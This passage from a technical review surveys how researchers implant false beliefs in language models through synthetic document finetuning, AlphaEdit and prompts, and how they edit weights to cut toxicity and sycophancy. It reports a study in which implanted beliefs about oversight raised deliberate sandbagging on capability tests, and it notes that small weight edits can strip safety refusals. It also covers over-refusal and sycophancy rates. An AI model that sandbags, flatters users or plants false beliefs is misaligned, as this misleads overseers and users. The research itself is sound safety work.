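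In the main tests, the team implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 versions of the system prompt, designed to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as a change of object, such as changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F.

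Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) took more work. A language model generated types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks) and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The team mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used LoRA to train Llama to predict the text, much as in its original training.

### From baking a cake to arguing about it

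Most recipes bake cakes at about 350°F. The implanted false belief is that professionals use 450°F, frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The simplest test is to ask the model about baking directly. Researchers might also give it a downstream task, such as writing code for a smart oven, without mentioning the claim. To test causal implications, they might ask which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs.

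The most indirect test is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from guesses about each part of a problem. To estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting the false world, fitting the real one, or ambiguous, and the team left out the ambiguous answers.

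To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The table shows the general pattern, but the egregious claims are often exceptions.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
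|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks and questions | Usually used the claim | Seldom used it | Usually used it |
| Warning that the model had learned something false | Much less belief | Little belief | Slightly less belief |
| Looking for the error in a text | Often found it | Little belief to test | Seldom found it |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave way | Little belief to test | Usually held firm |

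The three models responded differently to a claim about a 2022 vote in Kansas. Voters there rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but the false claim was that they approved it by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model still gave the false result, including the margin, while the AlphaEdit model and the model with the claim in its system prompt both gave the true result. In the debate, the SDF model defended the false result throughout, whereas the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic".

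The opponent in that debate was not very strong, though. It mostly argued that such a narrow margin could not have changed the law so quickly, even though a narrow margin is enough to win. A model might defend a false result against that argument but give it up when shown the official count.

Another experiment supports this suspicion. Slocum and colleagues had the SDF models run a simulated web search that returned the true account, and the models' belief in the false claims fell substantially. But when the search returned the false account, the original model largely accepted it, despite having learned the truth in training. The drop therefore seems to reflect how readily models defer to an authoritative source in the prompt more than how shallow the implanted belief was. Whatever the cause, an agent that browses the web can lose an implanted belief when it finds the true account.

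More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to think critically about its knowledge. In the cake example, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across the six claims, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped the experiment at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. They suspect that nobody has yet trained models to question what they firmly believe.

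### What the judge was counting

One subtle false claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, a tendency supposedly discovered in 2018 by the fictional Dr Elena Marconi. Slocum and colleagues asked three models for a Fermi estimate of the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The prompted model cited the false discovery and estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The SDF model cited it at length and estimated $66 million.

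The first two models gave almost the same figure, but the judge would count only one of them as believing the claim. The judge checked the reasoning for specific details from the false world, not for a change in the final number. This is one example, and each figure would vary if the model were run again, but it shows that the test partly measures how readily a model mentions the claim.

Leaving out ambiguous answers has a similar effect. For Fermi estimates, the judge was instructed to classify an answer as ambiguous if it contained no detail that pointed to either world. If a model mentioned 450°F in 20 answers out of 100, 350°F in 5, and neither in the other 75, its belief rate would be 20/25, or 80%, even though only a fifth of its answers contained the claim.

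Results for claims from after the cutoff need careful interpretation for a different reason. The team chose surprising real events, so the original model also often treated the false versions, in which those events never happened, as likely. On direct questions, it declined to answer about half the time because the event was too recent, compared with 20% after SDF. The scores exclude these refusals.

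### Where implausible claims break down

SDF was least reliable on the egregious claims. Models trained on these claims used them less often in practical tasks and more often found the error in a text that repeated them. When shown full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, they usually did not choose the false one. Also stating the claim in the system prompt weakened belief in egregious claims, although it sometimes slightly strengthened belief in the subtle and pre-cutoff ones.

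Some models were inconsistent. The one trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Because the answer depended on how the user phrased the request, a test that used only one of the two formats would have missed the inconsistency.

The probability a model gives a false claim before SDF largely predicts whether SDF will implant it. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it put on the false answers. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's verbal ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

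To check whether the successful SDF models had only learned to pretend, the team told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on ordinary questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The team then tested both models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending would conflict with their training to avoid harm. The pretending model dropped the subtle and pre-cutoff claims much more often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence against simple role-play for those two classes of claim, though it assumes that avoiding harm outweighs a model's habit of playing along.

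### Truth probes on implanted claims

To look inside the model, Slocum and colleagues used linear probes for truth. They trained each probe on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real things, for example whether a certain airline was a company. From the activation vector a at the last token, the probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

Training sets the vector w and the number b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The team then ran the probe on pairs of statements about the implanted claim, one true and one false. A pair counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Suppose w·a + b is 2 for the false statement ("450°F") and −1 for the true one ("350°F"). Then p is 0.88 for the first and 0.27 for the second, and the pair counts. If the second score were 0.5, p would be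 0.62, the probe would classify both statements as true, and the pair wouldn't count.

Both SDF and the system prompt reversed most pairs, except those with the most egregious claims. But the prompted models gave up the same claims as soon as somebody challenged them, so passing this probe isn't sufficient evidence of deep belief. When the team added the warning about false training before running the probe, the prompted models' scores fell more than the SDF models', which matches their behaviour.

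A stricter test used adversarial probes, which are trained on implanted claims as well as natural ones. To save computing power, the team switched to Llama 3.1 8B and implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single model, using 40,000 documents per claim. They added 20 topics that they had not implanted. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 topics and then classified claims about the remaining one as true or false. If any single direction in the activations separated implanted falsehoods from truths in general, the probe should find it.

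The probes detected most of the false claims. They missed only claims that SDF had implanted, namely all of those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. For these, the probes found no linear difference between the falsehood and real knowledge. The SDF models defended the subtle claims well in conversation, but the probes could still detect those claims as false from the models' activations.

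A probe can use any consistent difference, including one left by the style of the documents, so these results don't show that the models secretly disbelieved the subtle claims. The 20 true implanted claims were meant to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic text. Without them, the probes detected more of the pre-cutoff claims, so SDF leaves traces unrelated to truth.

The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to see what an adversarial probe had learned. Some features responded to false statements. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, which may mean that the model represents an implanted falsehood somewhat as it represents a hypothetical. Others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may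 have learned to detect that difference.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried a different internal measure on Qwen3-8B. For each layer, they fitted a matrix J that approximates how a change in that layer's activations h would affect the final layer. They then converted Jh into words with the model's output matrix and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared among these while the model answered.

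Such words appeared often when the original model processed answers based on a false claim. In an SDF model, they were rare when the answers relied on the claim it had trained on, but not when they relied on other false claims. This suggests that training changed the model's belief about that claim rather than making it less sceptical in general. The comparison is imperfect because the original model rarely wrote such answers itself, so it had to process another model's text, which could have raised its count. Still, this method checks for signs of doubt while a model is using a claim, whereas the truth probes classify isolated statements.

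### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit was designed to replace one object with another for a named subject, not to implant a story. Slocum and colleagues found it difficult to convert a story into edits of this form. If an edit contains only the fact that "the amendment" passed by 52% to 48%, nothing connects it to Kansas in 2022. Including the full context makes the sentence long and interferes with the key, because the key comes from activations at the subject's last token, which also carry information about everything earlier in the sentence. The edit may then attach the new fact to the whole phrase instead of the subject.

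The team tried to improve AlphaEdit's results by writing many versions of each claim, but the extra edits did not consistently help. They describe editing the up-projection, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the down-projection. This adds some uncertainty, though it may be only a slip in the wording.

The awkward format is probably only part of the explanation. Shi found that even with single facts, AlphaEdit's edits seldom worked unless the question named the subject. A question about bakery maintenance doesn't even describe the claim about cake temperatures. With single facts, AlphaEdit would probably still have done badly on the indirect tests, though perhaps less badly on the direct ones.

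SDF also relied heavily on the language model that wrote its documents. That model worked out what the false world would be like, from recipes to research papers, and Llama learned the results. Some of the coherence in an SDF model may therefore come from that model's work rather than from Llama's ability to revise its own beliefs. JNO had similar help from its lists of related facts.

In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks and estimates that involved the claim only indirectly. The variety of the text made a large difference to how far the belief spread, and gradient descent alone was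 not enough to spread it.

The size of the weight change does not explain AlphaEdit's failure either. SDF normally used rank-64 LoRA. With rank-1 LoRA, beliefs were much weaker after one pass through the documents but strong after ten. So changes along a single direction in each adapted matrix can hold a belief that spreads, although training may have adjusted more matrices than AlphaEdit did. AlphaEdit lacked a way to find such a change from a list of short sentences.

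The comparison therefore gives developers good reason to prefer SDF when they want a complex claim to affect a model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about weight edits in general. A fairer test would use the same single-object facts for both methods, and would also give the editing method a list of consequences as detailed as the one in the documents.

### What the training documents need

The success of SDF depends little on how credible the documents are. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them altogether, made no difference to belief. Stating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent with it did help.

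Slocum and colleagues also tried labelling every document as false. In one version, each document began by saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. When asked, the original model easily recognised such documents as unreliable. More surprisingly, training on them still implanted the subtle and pre-cutoff claims about as well as before, and weakened only the egregious ones. Training a model beforehand on paraphrases of a public article about SDF did not help it resist the false claims either.

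Implantation did fail in one case, when the team trained the model on conversations whose system prompt described the false world and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt afterwards, the model no longer believed any of the claims. They suggest that training had strengthened a separate habit of role-play without changing the model's ordinary answers. If so, a future model that treated its training documents as fiction could learn to repeat a claim without believing it.

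### Costs and side effects

The documents average about 500 tokens, so one claim takes roughly 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The model usually comes to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for more plausible claims a developer can repeat a smaller set several times. Egregious claims need more varied documents. Belief in the egregious claim that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50% when the team trained on 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of on 40,000 once.

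SDF also makes models bring up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that the ALS drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and unanimous support from a US advisory committee. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio. SDF also changed activations inside a small Qwen model, shifting their average on unrelated web text in a direction that encoded the implanted topic.

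Mixing web pages into the training data reduces this problem, and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag reduces it further. The developers train the model to produce the text after the tag, but not the tag itself. The model learns to raise the topic after the tag, and raises it less when the tag is absent. With both measures, models could hardly ever identify which claim they had recently learned, but they often revealed it when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

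The tag may work partly by suppressing the belief. In *Believe It or Not*, it had little effect on belief depth. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a recipe that drops both the tag and the web text, on the grounds that the tag ties the knowledge to a trigger and makes it less available elsewhere. That recipe uses about 4,600 longer documents, or 10 million tokens, per false world. Its main drawback is that the model can recognise the belief as implanted slightly more easily. The better choice depends on whether a developer mainly wants the belief to be available or not to come up when it isn't relevant.

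Damage can also spread beyond the topic. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional things was real or fictional. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones, so perfect discrimination scores 1 and none scores 0. Models trained by SDF on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the Ondari River, but their scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed.

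An obvious possible cause of both findings is that SDF trains a model to treat confident text about invented people and discoveries as fact. The usual checks would miss this kind of incoherence because they test whether a model retains its earlier knowledge, not whether it has become more credulous about unfamiliar things.

Sutradhar and Roger's own method avoided most of this damage. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim stated in a tagged part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary SDF when a user pushed back. A further round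 of training penalised the model for mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores but made them harder to trust, because not mentioning the prompt was part of what the researchers were measuring.

### From belief to action

Alignment researchers mostly implant beliefs to see what a model would do if it held them. *Propensities Please* (2026) used SDF to implant a belief about oversight and then tested for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Six variants of the scenario changed the organisation, the cue that the documents had taught, or both. Sandbagging rose from 47% before SDF to 86% afterwards. The model never sandbagged on a plain version of the task, before or after training, so it had not simply become worse at tests.

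Beliefs don't always affect actions like this. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on SDF documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but not when asked loosely related questions, and their behaviour on downstream tasks didn't change. Training on conversations that stated liberal or conservative opinions did change behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias.

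The two results are compatible. A model that is told how its overseers will respond has an immediate reason to act differently, if it cares about the outcome. A fact about factory farming gives a model a reason to act only if the model also holds a relevant value, such as concern for animals, and SDF on facts doesn't necessarily teach that value. The smart-oven task is even easier, because the model can write the false temperature directly into the code.

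A model's behaviour can also change without a change in belief, because the model may copy AI systems that the documents show acting in a certain way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore checked each false world by hand, so that the documents described what the authorities reward but never showed models acting on it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects more generally that finding out whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes. A researcher who knows which documents were used in training still has to rule out role-play and beliefs that appear only in some contexts.

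Implanting a belief may also be unnecessary for some models. Sutradhar and Roger tried their method on alignment audits that use honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Early results were negative for the small model they studied, because it often acted as if it believed an ordinary system prompt describing the staged situation.

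## Reducing toxicity and sycophancy by changing selected weights

Developers can make a model less toxic or less sycophantic more directly than by implanting a belief. They can measure where the trait appears in the activations, then change the weights most closely tied to it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this for toxic language in *Model Surgery*, editing about 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B. Researchers have since looked for sycophancy in a single matrix, or divided an edit among many attention heads and neurons.

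### From a toxicity probe to edited neurons

Wang and colleagues first trained a linear probe on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe's input was the model's activations after the last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a comment. It classified 89.75% of new comments correctly. The probe has one vector for each label, and the vector for "toxic", w, is a direction in the activations associated with toxic text.

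The team then chose neurons using the gate projection, a matrix that each MLP layer in Llama has alongside its up-projection and down-projection. It has one row per neuron. The dot product of a neuron's row with the layer's input determines how far the neuron switches on, and a negative result leaves it mostly off. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 of these rows across its 32 layers. The team picked the 16,384 that pointed most nearly opposite to w, because those neurons should be off when the model is producing toxic text.

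They then added the toxic direction to each chosen row v:

v′ = v + αw

The multiplier α was 1.08 for toxicity. Adding a toxic direction to a gate row can make the model less toxic because the row controls when its neuron switches on, not what the neuron adds to the residual stream. After the edit, neurons that are normally off during toxic text switch on, and their output should move the residual stream away from toxicity.

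For example, let w = (1, 0), v = (−1, 0.5) and α = 1, so the edited row is (0, 0.5). If toxic text produces the input (2, 1), the edit raises the gate value from −1.5 to 0.5 and the neuron switches on. If a mathematics problem produces the input (0, 1), the gate value is 0.5 before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues found that w was almost at right angles to the typical activations for mathematics problems and other general tasks, which helps to explain why the edit did little harm to performance on these tasks.

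Each row has 4,096 entries, so the edit changes about 67 million weights. It is still a rank-one update in each layer, because it adds the same vector to every chosen row and leaves the other rows unchanged.

The method selects neurons by when they switch on, without checking what they output. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that those outputs will make the text less toxic. The more obvious approach, subtracting w from the rows most closely aligned with it, worked much less well. Wang and colleagues chose their version because it gave better results, and they say they have not fully explored the underlying principles.

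### Less toxic text at a small cost

The team used two sets of prompts that tend to lead models to write toxic text. ToxiGen's prompts are lists of hateful statements about social groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings. The general score averages four tests covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and questions in several languages. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

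| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | General score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 51.4% | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (LoRA) | 86.7% | 34.4% | 22.9 | 10.5 |
| Preference fine-tuning (DPO) | 68.7% | 8.5% | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Subtracting a toxic direction from activations | 53.5% | 15.9% | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9% | 5.2% | 34.9 | 6.53 |

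DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two responses. It preserved slightly more of the model's general ability than the edit did. It did nearly as well as the edit on RealToxicityPrompts but far worse on ToxiGen. Among the scores averaged to measure the edited model's general ability, the knowledge score stayed at 41.7, while the multilingual score fell from 48.1 to 45.6.

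Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on ToxiGen, probably because it trained on comments that Jigsaw labels non-toxic, many of which are in fact toxic. The probe was trained on the same faulty labels but still gave a useful direction. A linear probe has few parameters, so it may average out labeling errors that fine-tuning would copy.

Further tests varied the direction and the choice of neurons separately. With a random direction in place of w, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 41.2%. With w added to randomly chosen rows, it fell to 15.0%, which is most of the full effect. On ToxiGen, however, adding w to random rows barely reduced toxicity, leaving it at 74.5%. The result there was similar, at 76.4%, when the second quarter of the layers was left unedited. The location of the edit therefore seems to matter a great deal on ToxiGen but hardly at all on RealToxicityPrompts.

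The method also worked on Mistral 7B, where ToxiGen toxicity fell from 83.1% to 32.5%. On Llama 2 70B, toxicity fell only from 84.2% to 67.7%, although the result on RealToxicityPrompts was still good. Wang and colleagues used the same method to edit other traits. It raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B Chat refused jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 64.6% to 77.4%. In a separate experiment, they used a second edit to make the detoxified Llama 2 7B more negative in tone, and its toxicity stayed about the same.

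### What a lower toxicity score leaves open

Llama 2 7B is a base model, which continues text and has no training as an assistant. A lower toxicity score means that it continues hateful prompts with fewer toxic statements. Some of the published continuations contradict the prompt. One calls Native Americans "the original people of the land". Others only avoid the subject. After a list of insults about Chinese people, the edited model wrote about getting into a car and said "we will be in china in 10 minutes". Both kinds count as successes when scored for toxicity. Perplexity on ordinary text would not reveal the off-topic continuations either, because they follow hateful prompts.

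None of the tests measures attitudes expressed other than through toxic wording. A model could stop insulting a group and still rate its members' job applications lower, and neither toxicity benchmark would detect this. To be behaviourally consistent, the model would have to show less of the trait in that task too.

After the edit, the original probe became worse at classifying toxic comments and better at classifying harmless ones, so the activations for toxic text had moved towards the non-toxic side. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edit does what they intended. But the probe was classifying comments the model had read, not text it had written, so the result may also mean that the edited model represents toxic text as less toxic than it is. That would be a drawback if a developer used the model to moderate a forum.

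### Shrinking the dominant direction of one matrix

Wang and colleagues needed labeled examples to find a toxic direction. Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, claims that sycophancy can be found from the weights alone. It locates the trait in the dominant singular subspace of a single MLP matrix in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

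Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of the form σuvᵀ. The unit vector v is an input direction, the unit vector u is the matching output direction, and the singular value σ is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along v. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions. The dominant singular direction has the largest σ, and a dominant subspace contains one or more of the directions with the largest singular values.

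The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches inputs along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves inputs along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Subtracting 0.75 from every entry halves the larger singular value to 1.5, while adding 0.75 raises it by half to 4.5.

| Input | Original output | Dominant direction halved | Dominant direction raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5, 4.5) |
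| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.25, 0.25) | (2.75, 1.75) |

Like other rank-one updates, this edit also changes the output for inputs that only partly overlap with the edited direction, such as the one in the last row.

Noël measured sycophancy with forced choices, in which a model must pick one of the given answers. Shrinking the direction steadily lowered the rate of sycophantic choices. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the direction raised sycophancy on otherwise neutral prompts by 18 points. These opposite effects are causal evidence that the direction influences sycophantic answers.

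It is weaker evidence that the direction is specifically about sycophancy. A dominant direction affects most of what passes through a matrix, and Zhang and colleagues' work on repeated fact edits found that general abilities depend heavily on such directions. Noël likewise found that strong compression harms capabilities nonlinearly. The paper gives a rule for choosing a safe strength based on each layer's signal-to-noise ratio, which is also used to choose the layer to edit. On one small model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

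The edit failed on only one of the eleven models, Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël attributes the failure to compliance being spread across many singular directions, and reports having predicted it from the weights before testing the model's behaviour. This prediction tests the theory better than another success would have, though it covers only one model.

### Whether less agreement means less sycophancy

A forced-choice test can make a confused model look independent. If there are two options, a model that picks at random sides with the user half the time, so an edit that merely confused a very sycophantic model could lower its sycophancy rate from 90% to 50%. Such damage could therefore explain a fall of 31 points, but not a fall of 77 points, which must end at 23% or below, well under chance.

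A low sycophancy rate may also come from stubbornness. A model that never gives way would get a perfect score on questions where the user is always wrong, but a model that isn't sycophantic should still give way when the user is right. Agreement is also only part of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separable inside a model, so an edit might stop a model from endorsing a user's false claim about history without making it more honest about the user's poetry.

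*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* gives a competing account of where sycophancy is located in a model. Pandey studied twelve open models and found a small set of attention heads that signal that a statement is wrong. The same heads are active when a model judges an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% to 70%).

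Both accounts could be right. The heads might detect the error while an MLP matrix elsewhere pushes the model towards agreement, so weakening the matrix would let the signal from the heads prevail. Sycophancy need not be stored in either place, since Hase and colleagues showed that a fact can be edited successfully away from where tracing locates it. Pandey's result suggests that the useful change is in how a model acts on its knowledge, because the models already represent the user's claim as false.

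### Turning a steering vector into many small edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from an ordinary steering vector and use it to decide which components to edit. They compute a separate vector for the attention and MLP output of every layer, from responses with and without the trait. Added directly, such a vector would act like a bias and push every input in the same way. Steer2Edit instead makes a rank-one change to each relevant attention head's output matrix, and to each relevant neuron's column in the down-projection:

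ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the edit changes a component's output only along the trait direction. The vector k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1, and it is the input direction that determines how much the component writes along v̂. For any input h, the original component writes ‖Wᵀv̂‖(k̂·h) along v̂, and the edited one writes (‖Wᵀv̂‖ + λ)(k̂·h). The edit therefore scales the component's existing contribution to the trait, and does nothing when that contribution is zero.

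The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the component's output for an average input. If g is positive the component tends to support the trait, and if it is negative the component tends to oppose it. The formula is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)),

where the editor chooses ρ and α. (This α is unrelated to the one in Model Surgery.) With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with g = 0.20 then gets λ = 1, a head with g = −0.18 gets λ = −0.5, and a head with g = 0.10 stays as it is. Most components fall below the threshold.

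In the first test, the edit made chat models refuse more harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal rate rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on tests of common sense, programming and mathematics fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70B version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. These results support Sun and colleagues' claim that the edit offers a better trade-off than activation steering, but it still made both Llama models much less accurate, though it caused almost no loss on a vision-language model from the Qwen family.

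They also checked for over-refusal, using harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B Chat already refused 60.1% of these, and the edit raised this to 66.4%. Under the strongest steering they tried, the model refused 80.1% of harmful requests, fewer than with the edit, and 76.0% of the harmless ones, more than with the edit. So the edited model distinguished between the two kinds of request better than the steered one, and was not just more inclined to refuse everything.

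The truthfulness test measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved from 40.3% to 53.1% on TruthfulQA, and by a similar amount on a second benchmark, but its general accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. As with sycophancy, choosing between given answers is easier than volunteering the truth in conversation.

The result also depends on which model labels the responses for truthfulness. QwQ-32B labelled the responses used to build the steering vector. When Sun and colleagues relabelled them with Claude Opus 4.6, the two sets of labels agreed on only 83.8% of responses. The edit based on the new labels produced a smaller gain on TruthfulQA (50.6%) but did not reduce general accuracy. This kind of weight edit avoids training the language model on examples, but it still depends on how the examples that define the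 trait were labelled.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with fine-tuning on the same small datasets. Fine-tuning all the weights moved models towards each trait, but it reduced their general ability more than Steer2Edit did, and on the safety task it made them refuse harmless requests. Rank-one LoRA hardly changed anything. However, the fine-tuned models were trained only on examples of the desired behaviour, while the steering vectors used both good and bad examples. The comparison therefore tests fine-tuning on a small number of good examples, and doesn't include preference fine-tuning, which also learns from contrasts.

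### HeadEdit leaves the stored weights alone

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *HeadEdit*. Their method works at the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It doesn't change any stored weights or, despite its name, edit attention heads.

The team ran each model on pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and recorded the difference between the final vectors for each pair. They subtracted the average difference and used singular directions to find the few directions along which the rest varied most. If V is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the new logits are

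z′ = W(I − αVVᵀ)h,

where W is the unembedding matrix, h is the final vector and I is the identity matrix. With α = 1, the part of h along those directions disappears, and with a larger α it reverses. The bracket could belong either to the vector or to the matrix, so the same calculation describes steering and a low-rank weight edit. In practice, the program computes a correction at selected positions while the model runs and never writes a new matrix. Under the usual definitions, HeadEdit is therefore activation steering.

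He and colleagues tested sycophancy with open-ended questions in which the user challenged a correct answer or hinted at a false one. They scored whether the model resisted the false claim and, separately, whether its answer was correct. The table shows the correctness score.

| Model | Original | HeadEdit | DPO | DPO, then HeadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
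| Gemma 3 4B | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 58.5% |

Preference fine-tuning with DPO (using LoRA) beat HeadEdit on all three models, narrowly on Gemma and clearly on the others. HeadEdit was better than DPO at stopping models from making unnecessary tool calls, and the results for over-refusal were mixed. On Qwen, the sycophancy setting lowered the MATH-500 score by 5.2% and raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 3.8%.

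The tool experiments show why a test should cover both sides of a decision. One rival steering method cut Llama's unnecessary tool calls from 100% to 5.8%, but its overall accuracy in deciding when to use a tool fell from 63.2% to 41.1% because it also stopped making calls that it needed. The sycophancy test covers only one side. The user is wrong in every question, so the scores don't measure whether a model would still accept a valid correction.

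HeadEdit and DPO were related but not equivalent. They changed the logits in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.19 on Qwen and 0.29 on Gemma. Yet the part of the original model's final vector that HeadEdit uses, Vᵀh, predicted 57% of the variation in DPO's changes across new prompts on Qwen and 43.4% on Gemma. For the original model's ten most likely tokens, the figures were 88.1% and 71%. DPO's effect on a prompt therefore depends partly on information present before training, but this correlation doesn't show that DPO works by using those directions.

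### How concentrated a trained behaviour can be

Small weight changes can also remove trained refusals from open models. This implies that some of what safety training adds is concentrated enough that removing it has little effect on the rest of the model. A model that refuses reliably may therefore still have the knowledge and ability to comply.

Sun and colleagues' edits fit this pattern. Their best edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a small number of attention heads, whereas shortening a model's reasoning took changes to MLP neurons across many layers. How concentrated a trait is in the weights therefore seems to depend on the trait as well as the model. Editing a single layer also isn't always enough. When they adapted AlphaEdit to write refusals into one MLP layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

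If a trait is concentrated in part of a model, a developer can also fine-tune only that part. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found that fine-tuning all the weights reduced sycophancy but weakened general abilities, and proposed training only the components linked to the trait. Several of the attention heads it identified also gather information from other parts of the user's message, so sycophancy is not their only function. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses probes to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma 2 models and fine-tunes only those, matching or exceeding the best earlier methods on four sycophancy benchmarks. This method selects the weights before fine-tuning, whereas contrastive weight steering fine-tunes first and then does arithmetic on the resulting weights.

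Finding a trait with a probe is not enough to justify an edit, though. He and colleagues compared their directions with random sets of directions in the same activations. Probes could read the relevant behaviour better from larger random sets, but editing along those directions barely changed what the models did.

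## Adding and subtracting behaviours in weight space

Weight arithmetic treats the whole difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's as a direction in weight space, which a developer can add or subtract. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose which weights to change, as editors who use a probe to reduce toxicity or sycophancy must do first.

### Task arithmetic

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If θ₀ is the list of all the weights in a model and θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning on a task, the task vector is

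τ = θ₁ − θ₀.

The edited model has the weights θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the edit. If θ is the original model's weights, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. But λ can also be negative, and a developer can add τ to the weights of another model with the same architecture.

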